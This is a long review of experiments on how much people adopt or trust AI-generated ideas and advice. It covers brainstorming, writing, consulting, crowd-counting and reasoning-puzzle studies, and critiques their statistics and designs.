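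We also can't tell from the experiment whether borrowing was wise. ChatGPT's ideas scored 0.62 points higher for originality than people's ideas from older studies, but these volunteers seem to have been better at the task than the people in those studies. The control group's average, calculated from the paper's regression tables, was about 3.6 on the five-point scale, against about 3.3 for ChatGPT. If the two sets of scores are comparable, the typical volunteer had little to gain from copying.

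### People who rate themselves as creative

Before the first trial, participants moved a slider to complete the sentence "I am more creative than X% of humans". The average answer was 59. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the effect of labels depended on this self-rating. The table gives their model's estimates of how much the adoption score changed when people saw many AI ideas instead of two.

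| Self-rating | Change without labels | Change with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Low (10) | +6.0 | −1.7 |
| High (90) | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Among people with a low opinion of their own creativity, labels removed the effect of seeing more AI ideas. The 7.8-point gap between the two columns was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Among people with a high opinion of their creativity, labels made no significant difference (p = 0.59). The chance effect described earlier accounts for some of the increase from low to high exposure, but it should be the same with and without labels, so it can't explain the gap.

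The paper describes these two groups as the bottom and top 10% of participants, but its regression coefficients match estimates for people who set the slider at 10 and at 90. A setting of 10 is about two standard deviations below the average of 59, and three quarters of participants put themselves at 44 or higher. For someone at the average, the same model gives a gap of only about 2 points. The result is therefore mostly about people who think they are very uncreative, and the sample can't have included many of them.

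Under high exposure with labels, the model's adoption score was about 4.5 points higher for people who rated their creativity at 90 than for those who rated it at 10. This is hard to reconcile with the difficulty finding, since the same condition produced the correlation of 0.8. An obvious explanation for more adoption on hard objects is that people turn to AI when they doubt that they can do well alone, and the paper cites research in which confidence in a task reduced reliance on automation. By that explanation, people who think they are uncreative should be the keenest to adopt labelled AI ideas.

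The two findings could both be true. The slider recorded how creative people think they are in general, and a confident designer can still get stuck coming up with ideas for a tire. The researchers also suggest that people who doubt their creativity might feel they are competing with the AI, which could lead them to avoid its ideas when they can recognise them. Confident people might not feel this way. But the experiment didn't measure competitiveness or whether anyone felt stuck, so both explanations are guesses.

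The finding about self-ratings has much better statistical support than the one about task difficulty. It draws on differences among hundreds of people and more than 2,600 ideas, and the interaction has a p-value of 0.0001. The experiment therefore provides weak evidence for the simple explanation that self-doubt makes people knowingly adopt AI ideas, and somewhat stronger evidence against it. A more direct test would check whether people with low self-ratings borrowed more labelled ideas for hard objects than for easy ones, but Ashkinaze and colleagues analyse difficulty and self-ratings separately.

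### What an adequate test would need

The experiment would first need many more objects. If the true correlations were 0.8 with labels and 0.3 without, it would need about 30 objects to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they were 0.5 and 0.3, it would need close to 300. These estimates use a standard approximation and treat the two conditions as independent. No participant would have to see all the objects. Scoring the ideas would take some work, because the model that Ashkinaze and colleagues used was trained on 21 objects and was much less accurate for some of them. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.91 for a tire but 0.56 for a rope.

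The researchers should also measure difficulty beforehand, with a separate group that sees no examples. They could then choose objects that range from easy to very hard, instead of ranking five that may be about equally hard. Asking that group how hard each object felt would also be useful, because people decide whether to take help partly by how hard a task seems, and a low originality score doesn't mean that anyone struggled.

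A control group would provide the baseline similarity for each object. The main analysis would then test whether labels increase the corrected adoption score more for hard objects than for easy ones. To test the effect of knowing that examples came from AI, the researchers should assign each participant to either the labelled or the unlabelled condition, not both, so that the unlabelled group has no reason to suspect AI involvement. Afterwards, they could ask participants which examples, if any, they had used, and compare the answers with the similarity scores.

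No later preprint appears to have combined AI labels with prompts of varying difficulty in this way. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) also used the alternate uses task, but treated perceived difficulty as an outcome of the help participants received. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) made adoption a deliberate choice in one experiment. Participants read a short description of a creative task, then either accepted AI help or chose to work without it, and the adoption rate was the share who accepted. Making the same offer for easy and hard objects would show whether people choose AI help more often when they expect a task to be hard. Researchers would not have to infer that choice from how similar people's ideas are.

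## Other experiments on taking over AI ideas and text

In the sentence-writing study that Ashkinaze and colleagues compared with their own, AI examples helped people more on hard prompts. Unlike in the Ashkinaze study, though, people did not clearly borrow more from the AI on those prompts.

### Writing sentences from three words

Roemmele (2021), in *Inspiration through Observation*, gave 23 people three words at a time and asked them to write sentences containing those words in the same order. A good sentence would make a reader curious about the story it came from. Each person wrote two sentences for each of five prompts, then went through the prompts again and wrote two more for each with five machine-written examples in view. The examples came from a version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, that Roemmele had trained for the task.

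Another language model estimated how probable each word of a prompt was, given the other words. Roemmele called the most probable tenth of the prompts "easy" and the least probable tenth "hard". The easy prompt "his, body, relax" is nearly a sentence already, while the hard prompt "peculiar, rob, more" needs many more words around it. People put an average of 4.3 words between the prompt words for hard prompts and 3.0 for easy ones. This suggests the hard prompts took more work, though it doesn't measure how well people did without help.

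Sixteen readers then made 1,744 judgments. Each time, they saw three sentences for the same prompt and picked the one whose story they most wanted to read.

| Readers' choice | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Person's sentence, before seeing examples | 38.4% | 32.9% |
| Person's sentence, with examples in view | 35.4% | 37.5% |
| Machine's sentence | 26.2% | 29.6% |

The sentences people wrote with examples in view did significantly better than their earlier ones on hard prompts, and slightly but not significantly worse on easy prompts. Roemmele suggests that the examples helped little on easy prompts because people were already good at them.

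Roemmele measured borrowing with a similarity score much like the adoption score in the brainstorming experiment, using the sentences people wrote before seeing the examples as a baseline. For hard prompts, average similarity rose from 0.921 to 0.923, a tiny but statistically significant increase. When people wrote with the examples in view, their sentences were about as similar to the examples on easy prompts as on hard ones. However, Roemmele gives no baseline for easy prompts, so the amount of borrowing may still have differed between the two.

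The stage with examples always came second, so the better sentences on hard prompts may also be due to practice or to seeing the same words again. As evidence against this, Roemmele reports that the aided sentences readers preferred were slightly more similar to the examples than the aided sentences they did not prefer (0.925 versus 0.922).

The rules also required writers' sentences to differ from the examples, which prevented outright copying. Few writers would have wanted to copy the examples anyway, because they could make little sense, as in "He sat down in the woods he had used as a bath." The on-screen heading was just "Examples", so it is unclear whether the writers knew that a machine had produced them.

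### Less AI text in more demanding assignments

In an experiment with university students, Toker and Akgun (2024) found much less AI-generated text in answers to more demanding assignments (*The Role of Task Complexity in Reducing AI Plagiarism*). This seems to contradict the brainstorming result.

Researchers divided 123 information systems students in Turkey into four groups. One could use ChatGPT-3.5, one Google, one an electronic textbook, and one had no aid. Everyone completed the same three assignments on data privacy in the same order. In the first, students had to state facts, such as what the EU's data protection law requires. In the second, they had to advise a company on its privacy policies. In the third, they had to check a particular company's privacy notice against the law and suggest improvements. The researchers used Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, to estimate how much of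 each answer an AI had written and, separately, how much matched existing sources.

| Measure | Facts | Advice | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written text, ChatGPT group | 71.9% | 64.9% | 26.7% |
| AI-written text, Google group | 11.3% | 21.6% | 2.3% |
| Text matching other sources, Google group | 51.2% | 42.8% | 26.3% |
| Text matching other sources, textbook group | 49.0% | 23.7% | 16.6% |

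The detector clearly makes mistakes. It flagged 21.6% of the Google group's text in the second assignment, although these students were not allowed to use ChatGPT and staff monitored them throughout. Toker and Akgun recommend allowing for up to 20% false positives. Errors of that size are unlikely to explain a fall of 45 points in the ChatGPT group. But the detector can't find AI ideas that students have put in their own words, so some students in that group may have kept using ChatGPT and only stopped pasting in its text.

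The fall seems to have had little to do with trust in AI, since students with Google or a textbook also copied much less as the assignments became more demanding (see the last two rows of the table). Students can copy a definition from almost any source, but no textbook contains a finished evaluation of one company's privacy notice. ChatGPT could perhaps have written one, but some students found it less effective for the higher-order tasks, so it was sensible to rely on it less for those. The assignments also came in a fixed order, so there are other possible explanations, such as students' growing familiarity with the subject or with ChatGPT's weaknesses.

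Toker and Akgun ranked the assignments by Bloom's taxonomy, a standard hierarchy of learning goals from remembering to creating. The experiment therefore varied complexity but perhaps not difficulty, since the ranking wasn't based on how badly students did without help. The journal version, *Reducing AI Plagiarism Through Assessment of Higher-Order Cognitive Skills* (2025), recommends assignments that require higher-order thinking as an effective strategy against AI plagiarism. That advice may be outdated, because current models are far better at evaluating a document than ChatGPT-3.5 was, and students may have less reason to write the evaluation themselves.

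### How much AI text people keep

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues report a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some had access to GPT-4, some had GPT-4 and short training in prompting, and the rest worked without AI.

About half of the consultants developed a new shoe in 18 steps, from brainstorming ideas to writing a press release. For each answer by someone with GPT-4, the researchers found the chatbot reply that resembled it most and calculated

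retainment = 1 − (character edits needed to turn one text into the other ÷ length of the longer text)

A retainment of 1 means that the consultant submitted the reply unchanged. Individual consultants' averages clustered around 0.87, a score that allows for only a few changed words.

Keeping the AI's text seems to have helped on this task. Graders gave the consultants with GPT-4 an average of 5.7 out of 10, or 5.9 with training, compared with 4.4 for those without AI. Among GPT-4 users, those who kept more text also got higher scores. The researchers warn against assuming that people who kept a lot had stopped thinking, since someone may refine a prompt many times until the reply is right and then paste it in.

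The other consultants had to work out which of a company's three brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers had designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. Of the consultants working alone, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 and received training. Using AI therefore reduced the share of correct answers by about 14 to 25 percentage points.

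This is clear evidence of overreliance, but on a task that was fairly easy for people and hard for the AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what AI can do a "jagged frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to people may lie on either side of it. They did not vary how hard the tasks were for people, and they analysed retainment only for the shoe task, so we can't tell from their results whether people keep more AI text when they find a task hard.

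How much people keep may also depend on the form of the help. Welzel and Vincent gave participants a complete answer for an analytical task about a short story, but only an outline for a creative task. The complete answer increased word overlap between participants' texts and the suggestion from 0.104 to 0.128, on a scale from 0 to 1. The outline increased it only from 0.082 to 0.087, which was not statistically significant. However, 22 people said they had used the outline and only 15 said they had used the complete answer, although about equally many saw each. An outline contains few words to copy, so measures of text similarity can easily miss the use of its structure. Because the task and the form of help changed together in this study, we can't tell which of them mattered.

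### How AI ideas fare when people carry them out

People usually have to decide whether to adopt an idea before anyone has tried it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well experts can judge ideas at that stage in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out a randomly assigned research idea about how to prompt language models. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Reviewers had already scored the written ideas, and another group scored the finished projects. Neither the reviewers nor the people carrying out the ideas knew which ones came from AI.

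| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but this difference was not significant when each idea counted once. The study is therefore good evidence that the reviewers overrated the AI ideas on paper, but only weak evidence that these ideas were worse than the human ones.

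Reviewers who saw only the written ideas often assumed that a method would work. One of them wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Those who saw the finished projects also noticed missing comparisons and methods that needed a lot of computing. Stricter reviewing can't fully explain the drop in the AI ideas' scores, because the human ideas kept their scores for effectiveness. Some AI ideas included impressive but impractical studies, such as having native speakers judge a model's output, and in six cases the researchers carrying them out replaced human judges with automatic ones. After leaving out these six, Si and colleagues still found that scores dropped significantly more for AI ideas than for human ideas.

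Another possible reason is the way the system chose its ideas. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system started from 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Choosing the most impressive of very many ideas tends to favor ones that look better than they are.

The parent who needed a fundraising idea has the same problem when she chooses from ten chatbot suggestions. Suppose the suggestions vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and her impression of each is off by a random error with the same standard deviation. On average, her favourite will seem 2.2 points better than a typical suggestion but really be only 1.1 points better. If she instead chose from three ideas of her own that were just as good on average, her favourite would seem 1.2 points better than a typical one but really be 0.6 points better.

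She should therefore take the chatbot's idea, which is half a point better on average. But if she believes her first impression of it, she overrates it by 1.1 points, almost twice as much as she would overrate her own. If the task is so hard that she has only one idea of her own, the chatbot's advantage grows to 1.1 points, as long as its suggestions are still as good as hers on average. She then has a stronger reason to adopt its idea, although she overtrusts it exactly as much as before.

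*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) points out that success in developing new products depends on the best idea, not the average one. The best idea will be better if there are more ideas to choose from, if their average quality is higher and if they vary more. A chatbot can supply many ideas at little cost, but someone still has to recognise the best one.

The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study were not good at predicting how well an idea would work once executed. The correlation between an idea's effectiveness scores before and after execution was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. In the fundraising example, the correlation between the parent's impression and the true quality is 0.71. If it were 0.17, her favourite of ten suggestions would be only about 0.3 points better than a typical one. The estimate of 0.17 is very imprecise because it comes from just 24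 AI ideas, and the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.5.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones may produce ideas that hold up better in practice. But the low correlation for human ideas suggests that experts find it hard to predict how any idea will turn out.

AI ideas do not always look better than human ones at first. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared AI-generated economics papers with human ones and found that the AI papers were worse in idea quality, by 2.23 standard deviations, and in execution quality, by 0.90.

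### Overtrust without an answer key

When an experiment has no answer key and judges rate the ideas instead, the judges may overrate the same ideas as the person who adopted them. In the study by Si and colleagues, experts who rated the ideas on paper expected the AI ideas to be more effective than the human ideas by 1.2 points, so adopting the AI ideas would have looked wise if the study had stopped there.

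The brand task in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* had a right answer, but the researchers also asked graders who did not know it to score how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. Consultants with GPT-4 scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher out of 10 than those without. Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored higher. If the task had no right answer, the researchers would have had only these ratings and might well have concluded that GPT-4 helped.

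People's standards for judging ideas can also change over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), participants rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea in each of several surveys. The human-written idea was always the same, so a change in its score showed a change in the participants' standards. As the title indicates, their judgments drifted.

Carrying out the ideas gives a better measure of their quality, but Si and colleagues needed more than 4,000 hours of work to do this for 43 ideas, and the result still depended partly on the skill of whoever did the work. To establish overreliance, researchers would also have to carry out the idea each person would have used without AI.

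To establish overtrust, researchers would need to know what people expected of the AI's ideas. The reviewers who judged the ideas on paper predicted how effective each would be, but they didn't know which ideas came from AI, so trust in AI can't explain why they overrated them. To test whether trust in AI has an effect, researchers could tell a random half of reviewers which ideas came from AI and see whether this widens the gap between predicted and actual effectiveness. An easier approach is to use tasks that take some creativity but have a single right answer, such as word-association puzzles.

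## Advice experiments that vary how hard the question is

When a question has a right answer, researchers can measure how good the advice is and work out how far people should have followed it. They can also make the question harder without making the advice worse. Bogert, Schecter and Watson did this in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (2021), across three experiments with 1,500 people in total. They preregistered all three, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data.

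### Counting people in photographs

Participants estimated how many people were in each of ten photographs. Five were hard, with up to 5,000 people. The other five were enlarged corners of the hard ones and showed as few as 15. After each estimate, participants saw a suggested number and could revise their answer. The suggested number was the same whether the researchers credited it to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to the average guess of 5,000 other people.

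In two of the experiments, the suggestion was always exactly right. The table gives the weight of advice for a participant of average accuracy, calculated from the regression tables in Bogert's dissertation, *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms* (2021).

| Experiment | Source named | Easy pictures | Hard pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person saw one source | Crowd | 0.36 | 0.50 |
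| | Algorithm | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Each person saw both sources | Crowd | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| | Algorithm | 0.48 | 0.64 |

When the picture was hard, people relied more on both the algorithm and the crowd. The increase for the crowd was roughly three quarters of the increase for the algorithm, so most of the effect of difficulty was not specific to algorithms.

The crowd and the algorithm gave the same numbers, so the comparison also rules out better advice as the reason for the algorithm's extra increase. That increase is small and only just reached statistical significance in each experiment, but the three estimates were almost identical (0.036 to 0.038), so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

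The comparison can't rule out that people think computers are especially good at counting. Schecter suggests this in *People may trust computers more than advice from humans*, an article by the researchers' own college, the Terry College of Business at the University of Georgia. According to the paper itself, people may be less comfortable relying on algorithms for tasks that involve negotiation or generating ideas. We therefore can't assume that people would give ideas labelled as AI-generated the same extra weight on a hard brainstorming prompt.

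Bogert and colleagues mention two earlier papers with different results. In Abeliuk and colleagues (2020), people relied less on algorithms as tasks got harder. In *Algorithm appreciation*, by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), difficulty made no difference, but the test was weak. In the relevant experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice and then rated how difficult the guess had been. Everyone saw the same photograph, so only the feeling of difficulty varied. With about 100 people for each source of advice, the experiment would have missed a true correlation of 0.2 about half the time.

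### Did people move too far?

In the two experiments with perfect advice, the best weight on the advice was 1 for every picture. By that standard, people relied too little on the advice throughout, but they came closer to 1 on the hard pictures.

The participants didn't know that the advice was perfect, so it is fairer to judge their weights by what they could reasonably have believed about its accuracy. If errors are independent, a weight of 0.63 on the algorithm's advice is best when its typical error is about three quarters of one's own, which is a reasonable guess about an unfamiliar algorithm. A weight of 0.50 on the crowd's advice is harder to defend, because it is best only if the average of 5,000 guesses is no more accurate than a single guess. That could be true if nearly everyone misjudges the size of large crowds in the same direction, but otherwise averaging should remove most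 of the error.

Logg and colleagues tested this more directly by telling 671 people how the advice had come about. Some received the estimate of one other person, so the best weight was about 0.5. Others received an algorithm's estimate that drew on the guesses of 314 people, for which the best weight was close to 1. The actual weights were about 0.25 and 0.34. People relied more on the better source, but they also fell further short of the best weight for it. (The paper at one point gives the algorithm's weight as 0.66, which appears to be the shortfall from 1.)

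*Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (Gino and Moore, 2007), an often-cited paper on human advice, makes the opposite claim about hard tasks. It reported two studies in which people gave advice too much weight on difficult tasks and too little on easy ones. This would be direct evidence that people rely too much on advice when tasks are hard, but there are serious doubts about it. Don Moore writes that he believes Francesca Gino collected, entered and analysed the data, in an entry on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record who handled the data in their joint papers. He never had access to the raw data, and a replication failed to confirm the results. He is unsure whether the paper's claims are true. The crowd condition in the photograph experiments is therefore better evidence that people also take more human advice when a question is hard.

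The meta-analysis of advice-taking by Bailey and colleagues cites Gino and Moore on difficulty but does not test difficulty as a predictor. Its closest comparison is between questions with one objective answer and more subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. People took more advice on the subjective and uncertain questions when the adviser's description gave no hint of quality. Most of the advice in the analysis did not come from algorithms, and uncertain forecasts are not necessarily hard in the sense that people do badly at them.

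### Wrong advice on hard pictures

In the remaining photograph experiment, the advice was the correct number for half the pictures and double the correct number for the other half. The next table shows how much more weight participants gave to the correct advice than to the doubled advice, again calculated from the regression tables.

| Source named | Easy pictures | Hard pictures |
|---|---|---|
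| Crowd | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| Algorithm | +0.15 | 0.00 |

On easy pictures, people gave wrong advice less weight than correct advice, especially when it came from the algorithm rather than the crowd. On hard pictures, they followed wrong advice about as much as correct advice. Bogert and colleagues emphasise that people penalised the algorithm more than the crowd for bad advice, but their model implies almost no penalty for either on hard pictures.

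Someone who sees about 20 people in a picture will doubt a suggestion of 40, but may have no idea whether 2,000 or 4,000 is closer for a packed stadium. The hard pictures made it more difficult both to estimate the number and to judge the suggestion, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

People gave the algorithm's doubled figure a weight of about 0.6 on hard pictures and a little under 0.4 on easy ones. The harm depends on the first guess. At a weight of 0.6, someone who had guessed correctly would end up 60% too high, but someone who had guessed half the true number would go from 50% too low to 40% too high, a slight improvement.

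It is also unclear whether a weight of 0.6 was too high overall. A person who can't tell right advice from wrong has to give both the same weight. If the advice is exact half the time and double the true number the other half, 0.6 is the best weight for someone whose own guesses are right on average but typically miss by about 87% of the true number. Errors of that size seem possible when a picture shows a crowd of thousands. People clearly followed bad advice on hard pictures, but they may have had no better strategy.

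### Word puzzles with misleading answers

In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022) gave 154 participants 18 puzzles each. Each puzzle showed three words, and participants had to find a fourth that goes with all of them. For "cross", "rain" and "tie", the answer is "bow". After giving an answer, participants received advice and could change it. Half of the advice was misleading. In the example above, the misleading advice was "hair", which goes with "cross" and "tie" but not "rain".

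The advice was sometimes a suggested answer, sometimes a probability that the participant's own answer was right, and sometimes a suggestion that participants could buy for ten cents. As in the photograph experiments, the researchers credited the advice either to an algorithm or to other people.

The study's main conclusion is that people changed their answers more often after advice from an algorithm but were less likely to end up with the right answer. The counts in the paper show that the groups already differed widely in performance before any advice, so this is not as clear a case of overreliance as it looks.

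| | Algorithm | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 59% | 73% |
| Final answer right | 67% | 80% |
| Changed their answer | 31% | 18% |
| Right first answers that people abandoned | 6% | 3% |
| Wrong first answers that people corrected | 27% | 33% |

Both groups improved by a similar amount, about 8 points with the algorithm and 7 with other people. The algorithm group had more wrong answers to change, which explains much of the difference in how often people changed their answers. If both groups had started at the overall average of 65% right, then abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones at the rates in the table, the algorithm group would have finished at about 71% and the other group at about 75%. The algorithm label may still have done some harm, but the gap would be 4 points rather than the reported 13.

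The unequal start may be due to chance, since randomly assigning 154 people can produce groups of unequal ability. But the instructions named the source of the advice, so people who expected help from an algorithm could also have put less effort into their first answer. That would be a kind of reliance that doesn't show up in a count of changed answers. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

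The evidence of misplaced confidence is better. People given misleading advice by the algorithm were about as confident in their final answers as those given correct advice by other people.

The study provides little evidence about the effect of difficulty. The researchers classified the puzzles as medium, hard or very hard, based on how long people in earlier research took to solve them. At every level, participants changed their answers more often when the advice came from the algorithm. But the main analysis uses difficulty only as a control variable and doesn't test whether this difference grew as the puzzles got harder.

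### Experienced forecasters

A question can also be hard for one person and easy for another. Logg and colleagues compared 301 people from an online platform with 70 professionals in US national security, who made forecasts at work more often. Everyone estimated a man's weight and gave probabilities for three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the EU before July 2017. They then saw advice from an algorithm or from other people and could revise their answers.

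The professionals heavily discounted advice from both people and the algorithm, giving it less weight than the lay participants did. The lay participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to people's. The two groups' final forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the lay participants' when it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm made the professionals less accurate.

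One possible reason is that experience made the questions feel easier to the professionals without making their answers much better. If so, they would have underrelied on the advice because they overestimated their own ability, regardless of their opinion of algorithms.

But three events are too few to establish how much experienced forecasters generally lose by ignoring algorithms, and the advice about them was not reliably good. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. The advice scored 0.08, 0.42 and 1.55, an average of 0.68. Someone who answered "50%" to every question would have scored 0.50. The worst score came from advice that gave a 12% chance of new sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and the sanctions came on 29 December.

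### Bidding for an AI that makes mistakes

People often have to decide whether to use an AI before they see its answer, judging it only by how it did on other tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) studied this decision with 577 US adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to larger diagrams with branches. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

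Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams. They would write the instructions themselves and earn $0.50 for each diagram the tool drew correctly. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them. For a risk-neutral person, that is $0.50 times the probability of success.

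| Failures seen in ten attempts | Mean bid | Success rate that would justify the bid | Bid that the observed success rate would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% | $0.25 |

People bid less after seeing more failures, but the mean bid fell by only 6 cents, while the drop in the success rate was worth 20 cents. They also bid less than the tool's record seemed to justify, especially when it had failed only once. This caution may have been reasonable, since some people may have disliked the risk of losing money or doubted that they could write good instructions. Ten attempts are also limited evidence, and people may sensibly have given some weight to their experience with other AI tools.

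Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because such failures are more surprising. The mean bid was $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.161). The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a true difference of two or three cents, which is about the effect of seeing two more failures. Failures on simple diagrams had a slightly larger effect on how useful people said they expected AI to be. Stated trust may therefore have changed without a clear change in reliance.

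In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did respond to the type of failure. When the tool had failed five times, they bid significantly less if the failures were on simple diagrams. They may have started with weaker expectations about AI, or been less familiar with the idea that it can fail at easy things.

People may have learned where the tool was reliable even though the mean bids were similar. If the tool failed on the five simplest diagrams and succeeded on the five most complex, a participant who noticed this might bid almost nothing for simple diagrams and almost $0.50 for complex ones, for an average of about $0.25. A participant who noticed only that it failed half the time would bid $0.25 for every diagram. If prices were spread evenly between $0 and $0.50 and the pattern held, the first participant would earn about twice as much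 as the second.

Researchers need to compare bids for simple and complex diagrams to tell these two participants apart. Anthis and colleagues asked people how difficult each new diagram seemed, and the ratings generally rose with complexity, but they report bids only as averages over all eight diagrams. They have published their data, so other researchers could check whether people bid more for harder diagrams, and whether the people who did so were those who had seen the tool fail on simple ones.

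## Experiments in which a chatbot gives wrong answers

A high rate of following an AI is weak evidence of overtrust, because following it is usually sensible when it is right. Several researchers have therefore made a chatbot give wrong answers on purpose and counted how often people repeated them. This is a better test of overtrust, but some people would have made the same mistake alone, and others may have had good reason to trust the chatbot.

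### Reasoning puzzles with an optional chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which a chatbot gave wrong answers, with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers in total. Each participant answered seven puzzles that have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

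Participants could ask a chatbot, GPT-4o, about each puzzle inside the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It gave a short explanation with every answer. Using the chatbot was optional, and participants opened it for slightly more than half the puzzles.

In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with one got 71.0% right when it had the right answer (about 25 points more) and 31.5% when it had the wrong one (about 14 points less). These averages include puzzles for which people never opened the chat. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot when they opened it.

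| Experiment | Right without chatbot | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Across all three experiments, people followed 73.2% of the wrong answers they saw. Figures quoted from the paper can range from 58% to 80%, depending on which part they come from.

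These figures don't show how many people the chatbot misled, because its wrong answer was always the one that people tend to give unaided. The first experiment allows a rough correction. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but people opened the chat for only 52.8% of them. If an unopened chat window had no effect, accuracy fell by about 27 points when people opened it. So in about 80 of every 100 cases in which someone consulted a wrong chatbot, the person gave its answer, but in roughly 53 of those 80 they would have made a mistake anyway. By this estimate, the chatbot was responsible for about a third of the wrong answers that people "followed", which is still a large effect.

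The time limit made people much worse at the puzzles but hardly changed how often they followed the chatbot's wrong answers. They followed its right answers less often, perhaps because some ran out of time before entering them.

The bonus and feedback had a clearer effect. Participants earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers more than twice as often as the comparison group (42.3% against 20.0%) and followed its right ones slightly more often. People can therefore tell good advice from bad on these puzzles to some extent when they have a reason to. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because the same participants got both.

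### Surrender or a reasonable bet?

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", which they define as "adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone strategically hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem.

Their experiments, however, classified each case in which a participant consulted a wrong chatbot by its outcome, and did not measure thinking. Giving the chatbot's answer counted as surrender, while rejecting it and getting the puzzle right counted as offloading. By this definition, someone who carefully works out that the ball costs 10 cents, then asks the chatbot and gets the same answer, has surrendered. So has someone who adopts GPT-4o's answer because she decides it is probably better at puzzles than she is.

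Relying on the chatbot would not have been a bad decision. It was right about half the time, so a participant in the first experiment who copied every answer would have scored about 50%, slightly more than the 45.8% that people scored alone, and with much less effort. Participants with the chatbot scored about 51% overall. They had no reason to suspect that someone had tampered with it, and probably expected it to be right more often than it was. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

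The evidence of overreliance is stronger when people had a bonus and feedback. They got 64.2% right without the chatbot, so copying a chatbot that was right half the time was a poor strategy, and the feedback gave them a chance to notice this. They still followed 57.7% of its wrong answers. With the chatbot available, they scored 63.3%, so its wrong answers lowered their score about as much as its right answers raised it.

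These puzzles are also easy to check. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs $1 more, the total is $1.20, not $1.10. The effort of checking can excuse people who accept wrong answers to hard questions, but it is a weaker excuse here, at least for people who know what to check.

Participants who reported more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more and followed its wrong answers more often. This fits with overtrust causing this behavior. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their answers may partly reflect how they had just behaved.

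If people follow AI suggestions because they expect the tool to be usually reliable, they should stop when they learn that it is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their first experiment, 123 students answered two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, GPT-4.5 was always right for some students, right half the time for others and always wrong for the rest. After each conversation, students gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct.

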